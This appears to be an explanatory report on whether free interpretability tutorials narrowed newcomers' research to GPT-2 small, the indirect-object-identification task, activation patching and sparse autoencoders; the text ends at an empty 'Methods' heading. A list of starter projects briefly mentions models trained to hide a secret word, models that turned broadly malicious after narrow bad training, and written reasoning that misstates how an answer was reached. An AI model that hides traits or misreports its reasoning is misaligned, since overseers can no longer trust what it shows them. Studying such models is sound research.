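# Whether shared tutorials narrowed newcomers' interpretability research to a few models, tasks and methods

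## The model, the task and the two methods in question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) produce its behaviour. Since late 2022, free notebooks, software libraries and guides have let newcomers run experiments on the internals of language models within days of starting. For example, the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a notebook that runs in a browser and takes the learner through the analysis from a well-known 2022 paper, using the free interpretability library TransformerLens. In this report, an entry point is any free resource from which a newcomer starts. Its default is the model, task or method it uses unless the learner picks another.

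Many entry points to interpretability research used the same model, task and methods by default. The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The methods were activation patching and, later, sparse autoencoders. Critics of the tutorials argue that these shared defaults narrowed what newcomers studied until the field became a monoculture.

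*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) objects that much of the field's work uses simplified tasks and small models, and that many papers never check whether a result holds across architectures, datasets and tasks. It links such problems to the incentives researchers face, which is a different explanation from tutorials. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits GPT-2 small on IOI with sparse features, three and a half years after the task first appeared. This one paper shows that researchers still use the combination, but not that it is common.

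The charge is that newcomers' work was concentrated, that tutorials caused this, and that it did damage. The work may have been concentrated for reasons unrelated to tutorials, and even if tutorials were the cause, the concentration may have done no damage.

Concentration is the share of work that falls on the few most used models, tasks and methods, and only counts can establish it. The claim that newcomers' work is concentrated would look strong if GPT-2 small appeared in half of their projects, but would fail if it were one of a dozen models with similar shares. A famous paper or a popular notebook can't replace these counts, because it doesn't show how many projects used something else. Models, tasks and methods also need separate counts, because people could crowd onto one method while working on many different models.

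Blaming tutorials for the narrowing assumes that newcomers would have chosen more varied models, tasks and methods without them. The case would be stronger if people who learned from a tutorial kept to its defaults more often than similar people who learned some other way, or if choices of model shifted after a popular tutorial switched models. It would be weaker if researchers who never opened a tutorial made the same choices, or if research was already concentrated on them before the tutorials appeared. There are other plausible causes. GPT-2 small is free and runs on cheap hardware, and researchers can check a new method against earlier results if they use a task that somebody has already analysed.

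A monoculture is concentration high enough that one flaw in a shared model, task or method would mislead much of the field. To show that concentration did harm, a critic would have to identify both the flaw and the researchers it misled. Examples would include findings from GPT-2 small that others relied on and that then failed elsewhere, or a defect in a method that went unnoticed because nobody was using anything else. But findings might carry over to other models, or concentration might have exposed errors sooner because more people were examining the same result.

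If a finding about one model doesn't hold in others, how much that matters depends on what the research is for. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that interpretability is "idiographic", meaning that it describes individual cases, so nobody should expect one model's circuits to appear in another. The paper accepts that generalisation wouldn't matter in that case, but argues that the field seems to be looking for general laws. It quotes a 2020 argument by Chris Olah and colleagues that if the same features and circuits recur everywhere, researchers can catalogue them in something like a periodic table, and if they mostly do not, researchers should concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society. A small model from 2019 would hardly be among that handful, so the case for studying it rests on the hope that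 at least some lessons transfer.

### GPT-2 small

The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to *GPT-2*, the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts the weights, OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word using 40 gigabytes of text from web pages whose links Reddit users had rated well. The card showed about 10 million downloads a month in mid-2026. Presumably few of those were for interpretability research, but they show that the model is still easy to get.

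Hugging Face's default configuration for the architecture has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token in a prompt starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the prompt. This vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total that each later part of the model adds to.

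Each layer adds twice. Its attention heads go first, and they are the parts that move information between positions. A head looks back over the tokens so far, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there to the stream at the current position. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a sum. In slightly simplified notation, with $x^{l}$ for the stream after layer $l$,

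$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{Attn}^{l,h} + \text{MLP}^{l}.$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix that yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits to probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any logit into direct contributions from 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, after accounting for a rescaling step just before the end. A head can also act indirectly by changing what later heads do, which is harder to measure. Activation patching can measure both kinds of effect.

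### Indirect object identification and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022), Wang, Variengien and three colleagues studied how GPT-2 small fills in the name. They chose the task because it uses real language and has a clear solution. Of the two names, the right one is the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to their logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

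*Interpretability in the Wild* reported a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given task. The circuit had 26 attention heads in 7 classes, though an earlier workshop abstract of the paper counted 28 heads. Three of the classes do the main work, and the example sentence shows how.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads add the same information, but this takes two steps. First, previous-token heads record at the word "and" that "John" came just before it. Then, from the second "John", the induction heads attend to "and" and read that record.

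The next step happens at the final word, "to", where the model produces its answer. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on the signal about repetition, which steers later heads away from "John". Wang and colleagues separated two parts of this signal, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and found that position had the larger effect.

Name-mover heads carry out the last step, attending from "to" back to the names in the sentence. Because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They then copy whatever they attend to into the output. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

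There are three name movers and four S-inhibition heads. Two more heads, the negative name movers, push the model away from the correct answer, perhaps to keep it from being overconfident. Another eight are backups, which were unexpected. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The remaining nine are duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

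The usual test of such an account is faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Wang and colleagues disabled only the other attention heads and left the MLPs running. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated and keeps the rest. In this test the circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance.

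That figure deserves less weight than it often gets. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1. Wang and colleagues saw that faithfulness alone could not separate a full account from a partial one, so they also tested completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole classes. But the paper also reported that a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal produced a gap of as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

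The account led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating whichever name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a control sentence that repeated "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples by trial and error.

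Wang and colleagues did not explain how the MLPs contribute, though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. They looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a few heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of these attended to the names. They defended the study's narrowness by comparing it to biology, where close work on one species has taught researchers a great deal about others. This is a fair defence of one paper, but a weaker one when a whole field studies the same model and task. Whether the circuit held on other prompts and models became a separate research question.

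### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues found much of the circuit by swapping activations between runs of the model. The basic form of this method is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe it as a procedure with three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

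1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as the IOI sentence above, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt. A good choice changes only the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the saved output from the clean run.

If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the head carries information that matters for the choice. To put a number on it, take the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") in all three runs and compute

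$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In an invented example, the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 1.4. The effect is (1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.7, so patching this head closes 70% of the gap. An effect of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means the patch did nothing. The method suits a tutorial because repeating step 3 for each head in GPT-2 small takes only 144 short runs and gives a 12-by-12 map of which heads matter.

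The scores are also easy to misread. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both versions of the IOI sentence call for a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" does the same thing in each, and patching does not detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise varying the corruption by changing one name, reversing the order of the names or replacing all of them. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can look like a success. In the example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two names would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5, although it had restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

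The results also depend on the direction of patching. The procedure above is denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks. If two heads are both necessary, noising either one does damage, but denoising only one achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted. If each head is sufficient by itself, denoising finds both, but noising only one has no effect. The name movers and their backups are partly like this second case, so noising makes the name movers look less important than they are.

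Zhang and Nanda searched for the IOI circuit by patching one head at a time, and found different heads when they swapped a name in the prompt than when they added random noise to it. With the name swap, everything they found belonged to the published circuit, but they found only one of the three name movers. Recovering the whole circuit had taken path patching, a finer version that alters only chosen connections between components, and a lot of inspection by hand. A newcomer who runs only the basic head-by-head sweep therefore finds real parts of the circuit but misses others.

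### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors

Patching can point to a head or a layer, but each of those carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers wanted smaller units. Single neurons were the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. This can work because few features are present at any one time.

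Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model whose neurons each respond to a single feature by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons still responded to several. They explain this with a toy calculation, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

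The alternative is to leave the model as it is and untangle its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a particularly simple one. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a list of coefficients,

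$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $M$ has one row for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds the directions $f_i$ back together in those proportions:

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer directions active and generally makes the reconstruction less accurate.

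An invented two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. The activation is (2, 1), and the dictionary holds the two axes plus a third direction of length 1 that points along (2, 1). Reconstructing the activation from the axes takes coefficients of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3α, while the third direction takes a single coefficient of about 2.24, for a penalty of 2.24α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the single direction. If activations like (2, 1) are common in the data, training favors learning that direction, and a person can then read the texts that activate it and try to name it. Real dictionaries are far bigger than this one. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations.

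In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that doing well on it doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the structure a researcher is looking for. In a real language model, nobody has the true list of features to compare against.

In these two 2023 papers, Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer model, and Cunningham and colleagues mainly used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, so neither paper relied on GPT-2 small. But to check whether their directions affected behaviour, Cunningham and colleagues patched them on IOI, which they said they chose because it was a simple behaviour that others had already studied. Their choice of task therefore followed earlier research, which is slight evidence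 against the idea that tutorials determined it.

Two simpler tools later became rivals to SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may never use it. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha u$, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. In these forms, both tools start from examples sorted by a property chosen in advance, whereas an SAE trains on unsorted activations and researchers name its features afterwards.

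## What tutorials and libraries put in front of a newcomer

Neel Nanda, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote much of the early teaching material and built TransformerLens and its demo notebooks. In December 2022, Nanda published a guide for beginners and the start of a list of 200 research problems. Nanda also wrote a short guide for people attending a weekend hackathon. At the top of the beginners' guide, Nanda apologised that most of its links led to Nanda's own work, since few other people were making such resources. GPT-2 small therefore appears in several of these resources partly because Nanda kept choosing it, so a newcomer who saw it in all of them was seeing one person's recommendation repeated.

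### Notebooks and exercises

In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda recalls leaving Anthropic and finding plenty of free software for training and running models but very little for looking inside them. Nanda wrote TransformerLens to make the gap between having an idea and seeing a result as short as possible. The library could load more than 40 models, but the notebook uses GPT-2 small. Loading it takes one line of code:

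`model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")`

The learner saves every activation from one run, then switches off a single attention head in the first layer. This raises the model's loss (its average prediction error) on a sentence from 4.00 to 5.45.

The tutorial next applies activation patching to IOI. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in which name appears a second time, and changing that name moves the logit difference from 4.28 to −2.74. The code then copies the clean residual stream into the corrupted run, one layer and one position at a time. With 12 layers and 17 tokens, including a start-of-text marker, this takes 204 short runs. In the resulting map, the important information stays at the repeated name until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last word. Wang and colleagues had attributed that step to the S-inhibition heads, so the learner's first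 patching experiment reproduces part of a published circuit.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* from TransformerLens uses IOI throughout. With eight prompts, Nanda gets an average logit difference of 3.55, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues found over 100,000 sentences. The learner first splits that difference into the direct contribution of each layer and head, a technique called direct logit attribution, and works backwards from there. Nanda admits to trading rigour for speed, and to cheating somewhat by knowing the answer in advance. In TransformerLens' *Tutorials*, the library's list of demos, the entry for this notebook ends with "Steal liberally from this!", and the code is deliberately generic so that learners can paste it into projects on other tasks and models.

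Other teachers built on the library and kept its model. The first step in the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, under the heading "Getting a model to play with", is the same line of code. The tutorial requires only basic Python and a free account on Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks in a browser.

ARENA, a much longer set of exercises by Callum McDougall, comes with worked solutions. TransformerLens' *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability* highlights three of the ARENA tutorials. In the first, learners write GPT-2 from scratch. The second introduces TransformerLens through induction heads, and in the third, learners replicate the IOI paper with direct logit attribution, activation patching and path patching. Wang and colleagues needed path patching to recover the whole circuit, so learners who complete the third tutorial go well beyond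 the basic sweep over heads.

University and online courses pointed students to the same starting points. A course page at Calvin University lists the hackathon, the 200 problems and the IOI paper among its introductory links, next to work on BERT (an older language model) and on a model that plays the board game Othello. *Finding circuits in language models*, an unsigned page from a 12-week course, assigns activation patching on GPT-2 small and IOI to week five, with two ARENA sections as the companion notebook. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the ARENA tutorials with much of the study's foundational knowledge but studies a different task, how models learn a type of number sequence.

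### The first guide and the problem list

In Nanda's 2022 guide, the reader learns some machine learning, writes a version of GPT-2, then gets to know the tools. One optional exercise is to "Use TransformerLens to load GPT-2 Small in a Colab notebook" and plot its activations. When a reader asked how long all this would take, Nanda guessed between 35 and 100 hours but called the figures extremely uncertain. After these steps, the reader could extend a paper, take a problem from the list or read around the field. For the first two, Nanda suggested starting from the code in the IOI notebook.

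In the guide, Nanda also advised beginners to start with a small model, anywhere from one layer to 2 billion parameters, and called going for the largest a common mistake. Nanda considered 6 or 7 billion parameters the reasonable maximum. GPT-2 small is near the bottom of the recommended starting range, which also included models 16 times its size.

The pull towards IOI is easiest to see in the problem list. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda graded problems from A, for those a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, for ambitious, roughly sketched ones. In the post on circuits in real language models, he counted maybe three well-understood examples at the time and wanted at least 20. Eleven of the post's problems extend the IOI paper, including the only three with a plain A grade. Anyone who wanted an easy first project on a real language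 model was therefore likely to end up on IOI.

One of the three does change the model, though. Learners test whether the same circuit appears in five versions of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers trained from different random starting points, and Nanda noted that the existing code would almost work for this. Other problems in the post keep GPT-2 small but change the task, for instance to completing three-letter acronyms or turning a person's name into an email address. Another problem is about choosing the right pronoun. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) cites a project from a 2023 interpretability hackathon that looked for a gendered-pronoun circuit in GPT-2 small. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the team took its idea from the list.

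In the guide for the weekend hackathon, Nanda told participants to skim the main demo and copy as much as possible from the two notebooks. Defaults probably mattered most here, because a team with two days has little time to write new code.

### Ready-made sparse autoencoders

Anyone who wanted to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023 usually had to train one, which requires a great many activations. In 2024 Joseph Bloom released trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, covering the residual stream at all 12 layers, with 24,576 directions in each. The SAELens library can load one with a few lines of code. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, has an automatically written label for every direction. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* calls this release the "de-facto reference" for GPT-2 small.

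The SAEs gave newcomers another reason to choose the same model. The online *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 small for learning the basics because it is "Well-studied, fast, many tutorials". The first and third reasons depend on what other people have already done, so they get stronger each time somebody follows the advice. The guide also recommends GPT-2 small to anyone who needs trained SAEs, on the grounds that it had the most complete coverage in 2025. That was doubtful by then, because Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has SAEs for every layer of models in the newer Gemma 2 family. The guide's table of available SAEs omits Gemma Scope.

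The table below sets out what each of these entry points uses unless the learner chooses otherwise.

| Entry point | Model | Worked task | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demo, TransformerLens | GPT-2 small | IOI, then repeated random tokens | Switching off heads, activation patching |
| Exploratory demo, TransformerLens | GPT-2 small | IOI | Direct logit attribution, activation patching |
| ARENA exercises | GPT-2 | Induction heads, IOI | Direct logit attribution, activation patching, path patching |
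| Nanda's 2022 guide | GPT-2 small for practice, then any small model | None fixed, but starter code from the IOI notebook | Those of the chosen paper or problem |
| 200 problems, Nanda | Varies by topic | Varies, with the easiest circuit problems on IOI | Varies |
| Hackathon guide | Toy models up to real language models | Varies, with starter code from the demos | Varies |
| Bloom's SAEs | GPT-2 small | None | Sparse autoencoders |

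### How a default becomes a project

A newcomer who has finished the IOI notebook and wants a first project already has a loaded model, suitable prompts, a measure of success and code for the plots. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that one shared implementation covers many GPT-style models, so running the same analysis on another model should mostly mean changing the model's name in one line. The learner also has to check the prompts, because the notebook needs every name in them to be a single token and every prompt to have the same number of tokens, and different models split text differently.

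Changing the task takes more work than changing the model. The newcomer has to find something the model can do, write prompts that vary in only one respect, and make sure there is one clearly right answer and one clearly wrong one. Without those two answers, the logit difference is meaningless. Nanda advised beginners to look for tasks with these properties and gave IOI as a great example. If newcomers choose the easier change, they will probably try a new model sooner than a new task.

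A known answer also helps with debugging. If a learner's patching map for IOI shows nothing in layers 7 and 8, the code is probably wrong. On a task nobody has studied, an empty map could mean a bug, a bad choice of prompts or a real discovery. Experienced researchers value known answers too. For *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, staff at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs that describes computation across several layers, on GPT-2 small. They tested these on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to produce a larger number than one given in the prompt, because researchers had already worked out its circuit.

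*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, shows how much of a study can be built from ready-made parts. In it, Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi asked whether a model's activations differ between the prompts it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. They chose IOI because GPT-2 small fails it often enough to compare the two groups, a program can score the answers, and they could check their results against existing literature. They loaded the model through TransformerLens and Bloom's layer 8 SAE through SAELens, and took the labels from Neuronpedia. Their prompts followed Wang and colleagues' templates, with 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence forms.

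GPT-2 small completed 239 of the 300 prompts correctly, or 79.7%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared each of the 24,576 features across the 239 successes and 61 failures, and 146 differed significantly after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest of these had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its Neuronpedia label was about cryptographic keys, but it responded to the word "keys". The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts in which one person gives another "the keys", and 19 of the other 255.

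Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the feature causes the model's failures by removing it from the residual stream. Accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, but it should have risen if the feature were the cause. They also trained a simple classifier to predict failures. It did about as well on the raw activations as on the 100 most informative SAE features, scoring 0.929 and 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then regenerated the prompts from different random seeds. Across five seeds in all, the failure rate on "keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one.

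The "keys" failures may be a result of how answers were scored. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and a model that wrote "the" would fail even if it still ranked Mary above John. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% counts a prompt as correct whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one, so the two accuracy figures measure different things. Nanda's notebook recommends the logit difference because it compares the two names regardless of whether the model would produce a name at all. Researchers who use ready-made prompts can still get misleading results if they change the scoring.

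The main run took about twenty minutes on a laptop without a separate graphics processor, and each of the three checks took less than ten more. To do the same study on a new task and a recent model, a researcher would need:

- A task that the model fails some of the time. A recent model would probably find IOI too easy. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest small sets of web-browsing or other agent tasks, which take many steps and are harder to score than a single word.
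- New prompts that vary in controlled ways. Without the fixed list of eight objects, nobody would have noticed that "keys" was the odd one out.
- An SAE for that particular model. Gemma Scope would do for Gemma 2, but for many other models the researcher would have to train one.
- Labels for its features, or the time to read the texts that activate them.
- A graphics processor with enough memory. The *Model Selection Guide* estimates about 1 GB for GPT-2 small and 28 GB for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.
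- Some other way to check the results, because there would be no published circuit to compare with.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the move to larger models as straightforward, but they had not made it.

### What else the same resources offered

Anyone who read past the defaults found a much wider choice. The 12 demos in TransformerLens' list include a small model that learns modular addition, the Othello model, and a notebook for Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Nanda's 200 problems come in nine categories, including image models, reinforcement learning (training a model to act by rewarding it) and training dynamics (how circuits form while a model learns). Even in the post on real language models, Nanda recommended other models when GPT-2 small was a bad fit. Nanda recommended GPT-Neo or Pythia for circuits that handle computer code, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 on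 code. For addition, Nanda suggested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters, since smaller models can't do it well enough.

Nanda also conceded in the post that a reader could fairly call IOI a cherry-picked task on a tiny model, but replied that the work had still revealed general facts, such as the existence of backup heads. Nanda wrote that the field really wanted work on less convenient problems, but that a beginner should learn on an easy one first. In the 2022 guide, Nanda described checking how far a paper's claims transfer to other models as "a good default" for anyone extending the paper. The hackathon guide likewise suggests looking for the IOI circuit in other models. These instructions to test whether results generalise count against the idea that the tutorials taught people to treat GPT-2 small as the only model worth studying.

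The *Model Selection Guide* distinguishes learning from research. For what it calls "serious research", it recommends Pythia models with 410 million or 1 billion parameters, which come with 154 saved checkpoints from training. Its list of common mistakes includes assuming that a technique that works on GPT-2 will also work on Llama. In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the problem list saying that it was fairly out of date, left out SAEs, and was no longer a reliable source of problems worth working on.

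Some alternatives came with more help than others. TransformerLens is a library for GPT-style language models, so someone who chose an image model or a reinforcement learning agent could not use most of the demo code. The modular addition and Othello projects had their own notebooks, which made them more comparable to IOI as starting points. Nanda recommended against very large models for a first project because they are slow and many do not fit on a single graphics processor. A beginner with a free Colab account and a few days to spend therefore had considerably fewer practical options than the wide range available in principle.

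### The 2025 guide

Nanda's new guide, published in September 2025, repeats the 2022 advice to learn the basics quickly and then do research, but now limits the first stage to one month. Readers should understand four techniques well enough to code each one on "a simple model like GPT-2 Small": activation patching, linear probes, using SAEs, and reading the texts that most activate a feature. Steering vectors and direct logit attribution are optional. In one exercise, the learner makes a "happiness" vector for a model such as GPT-2 small by averaging its activations on 32 happy prompts and subtracting the average on 32 sad ones. The learner then adds the vector while the model generates text, and asks another language model to rate how happy the text sounds.

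The model recommended for practice, then, had not changed in almost three years. IOI was probably still included too, since Nanda still recommended ARENA's section on activation patching, which the 12-week course pairs with IOI. The list of methods had grown and now included SAEs. Nanda wanted readers of ARENA's SAE chapter to understand intuitively what SAEs are, have a sense of their strengths and weaknesses, and be able to use one that somebody else had released, but told them not to worry about training their own.

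For research, the default was different. Nanda called Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, "a good default model family", because it comes in a range of sizes and can run with or without written-out reasoning. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 were decent alternatives, and Nanda warned that the best choice changes often. The guide has seven suggestions for starter projects, and none of them uses IOI or requires GPT-2 small:

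- Replicate the finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, then try this on another model.
- Apply methods for studying reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to new kinds of prompt.
- Rebuild linear probes for true and false statements on a more modern model, and try to break them.
- Use the diagrams on Neuronpedia that trace how features affect one another in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, then check the resulting hypothesis another way.
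- Find the secret word that researchers trained into a set of "taboo" models.
- Explore models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code.
- Look for the cause when a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer.

The taboo models are model organisms, which are language models trained to have a hidden trait so that researchers can test methods for finding it. They share one of IOI's main attractions for a newcomer, which is that the researcher knows the right answer in advance. The refusal project shares another, since Nanda points out that a learner can reuse the same data on a new model.

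Some of the practical reasons for staying with GPT-2 small and IOI had also weakened by then. In the new guide, Nanda recommends using language models to write test prompts and much of the experimental code, which makes a new task easier to set up. A second library, nnsight, lets people study some models on its makers' servers, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Nanda also warns newcomers about the field's fads, but only for later projects. The guide's advice for first projects is not to worry about novelty, so a beginner could still follow it and spend a few days on IOI.

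## How concentrated the work was, by model, task and method

The tutorials' defaults show what newcomers saw first, but finding out what they went on to study requires counting projects and papers. Two numbers are useful for summarising those counts. The simpler is the top share, such as the percentage of papers that use the most popular model. It ignores how the remaining papers are distributed, so it is the same for a field split evenly between two models as for a field where half the papers use one model and the rest are spread over fifty.

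The effective number of items takes the whole distribution into account. If $p_i$ is the share of item $i$,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives 4 for four models with equal shares, and 1 for a single model with all the work. If five models have shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, for example, the squares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.32, and 1 / 0.32 is about 3.1, so the work is about as concentrated as if researchers had divided it equally among three models.

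Both numbers depend on what counts as one use. Suppose ten papers each study GPT-2 small and two newer models, with no newer model shared between papers. GPT-2 small appears in all ten papers but makes up only a third of the 30 uses, and the effective number is 7.5. The field looks as if it has one model when counted by paper, but fairly varied when counted by use. Whether it is a monoculture depends on how the papers use the newer models. If each paper repeats its main experiment on all three models, a quirk of GPT-2 small will probably show up.

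### Models

The most thorough count comes from a neighbouring field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on what language models know about syntax, and classed 140 of them as mechanistic. The papers covered 54 models, but BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and the top four (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) for 62%. The effective number of models was therefore roughly between 5 and 8, depending on how GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT divide their 32%.

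BERT and its variants together made up 58% of the results, so counting them as one model brings the effective number of models below 3. Whether to group them depends on the problem. A quirk in BERT's own weights would affect only the results on BERT itself, while a flaw in the design the whole family shares would affect all 58%. The same ambiguity arises with GPT-2, because some papers name the family without giving the size.

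Graichen and colleagues counted each model once per paper, which gave 609 uses. If the 30% is a share of those uses, as it appears to be, BERT was in about 183 papers, or 54% of the papers. This is heavy concentration, but much of it predates Nanda's first guide, since the number of papers on syntax peaked in 2022. It also faded, since early work mostly used models that read text in both directions, as BERT does, while later work mostly used GPT-style models. Only 13% of the studies compared the two types.

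Nothing as good is available for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small models. They support this with three citations, all from 2022, and don't give a share. Their public collection of papers on GitHub could be a starting point for a proper count. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, recorded the architecture, technique and model size for each source in their review. But they prioritized high-impact work and papers from 2025 and 2026, so a tally of their sources would partly reflect those choices.

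Even the size of the field is hard to measure. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 across three venues, after 3.7-fold growth. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried several search terms and found none adequate. "Mechanistic interpretability" mostly returned medical papers about mechanistic explanations, while adding "neural networks" excluded relevant work. A search of the Web of Science database found just 24 papers. Any estimate of GPT-2 small's share of the field therefore depends on how the field is defined, and different search terms could give very different results.

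### Methods

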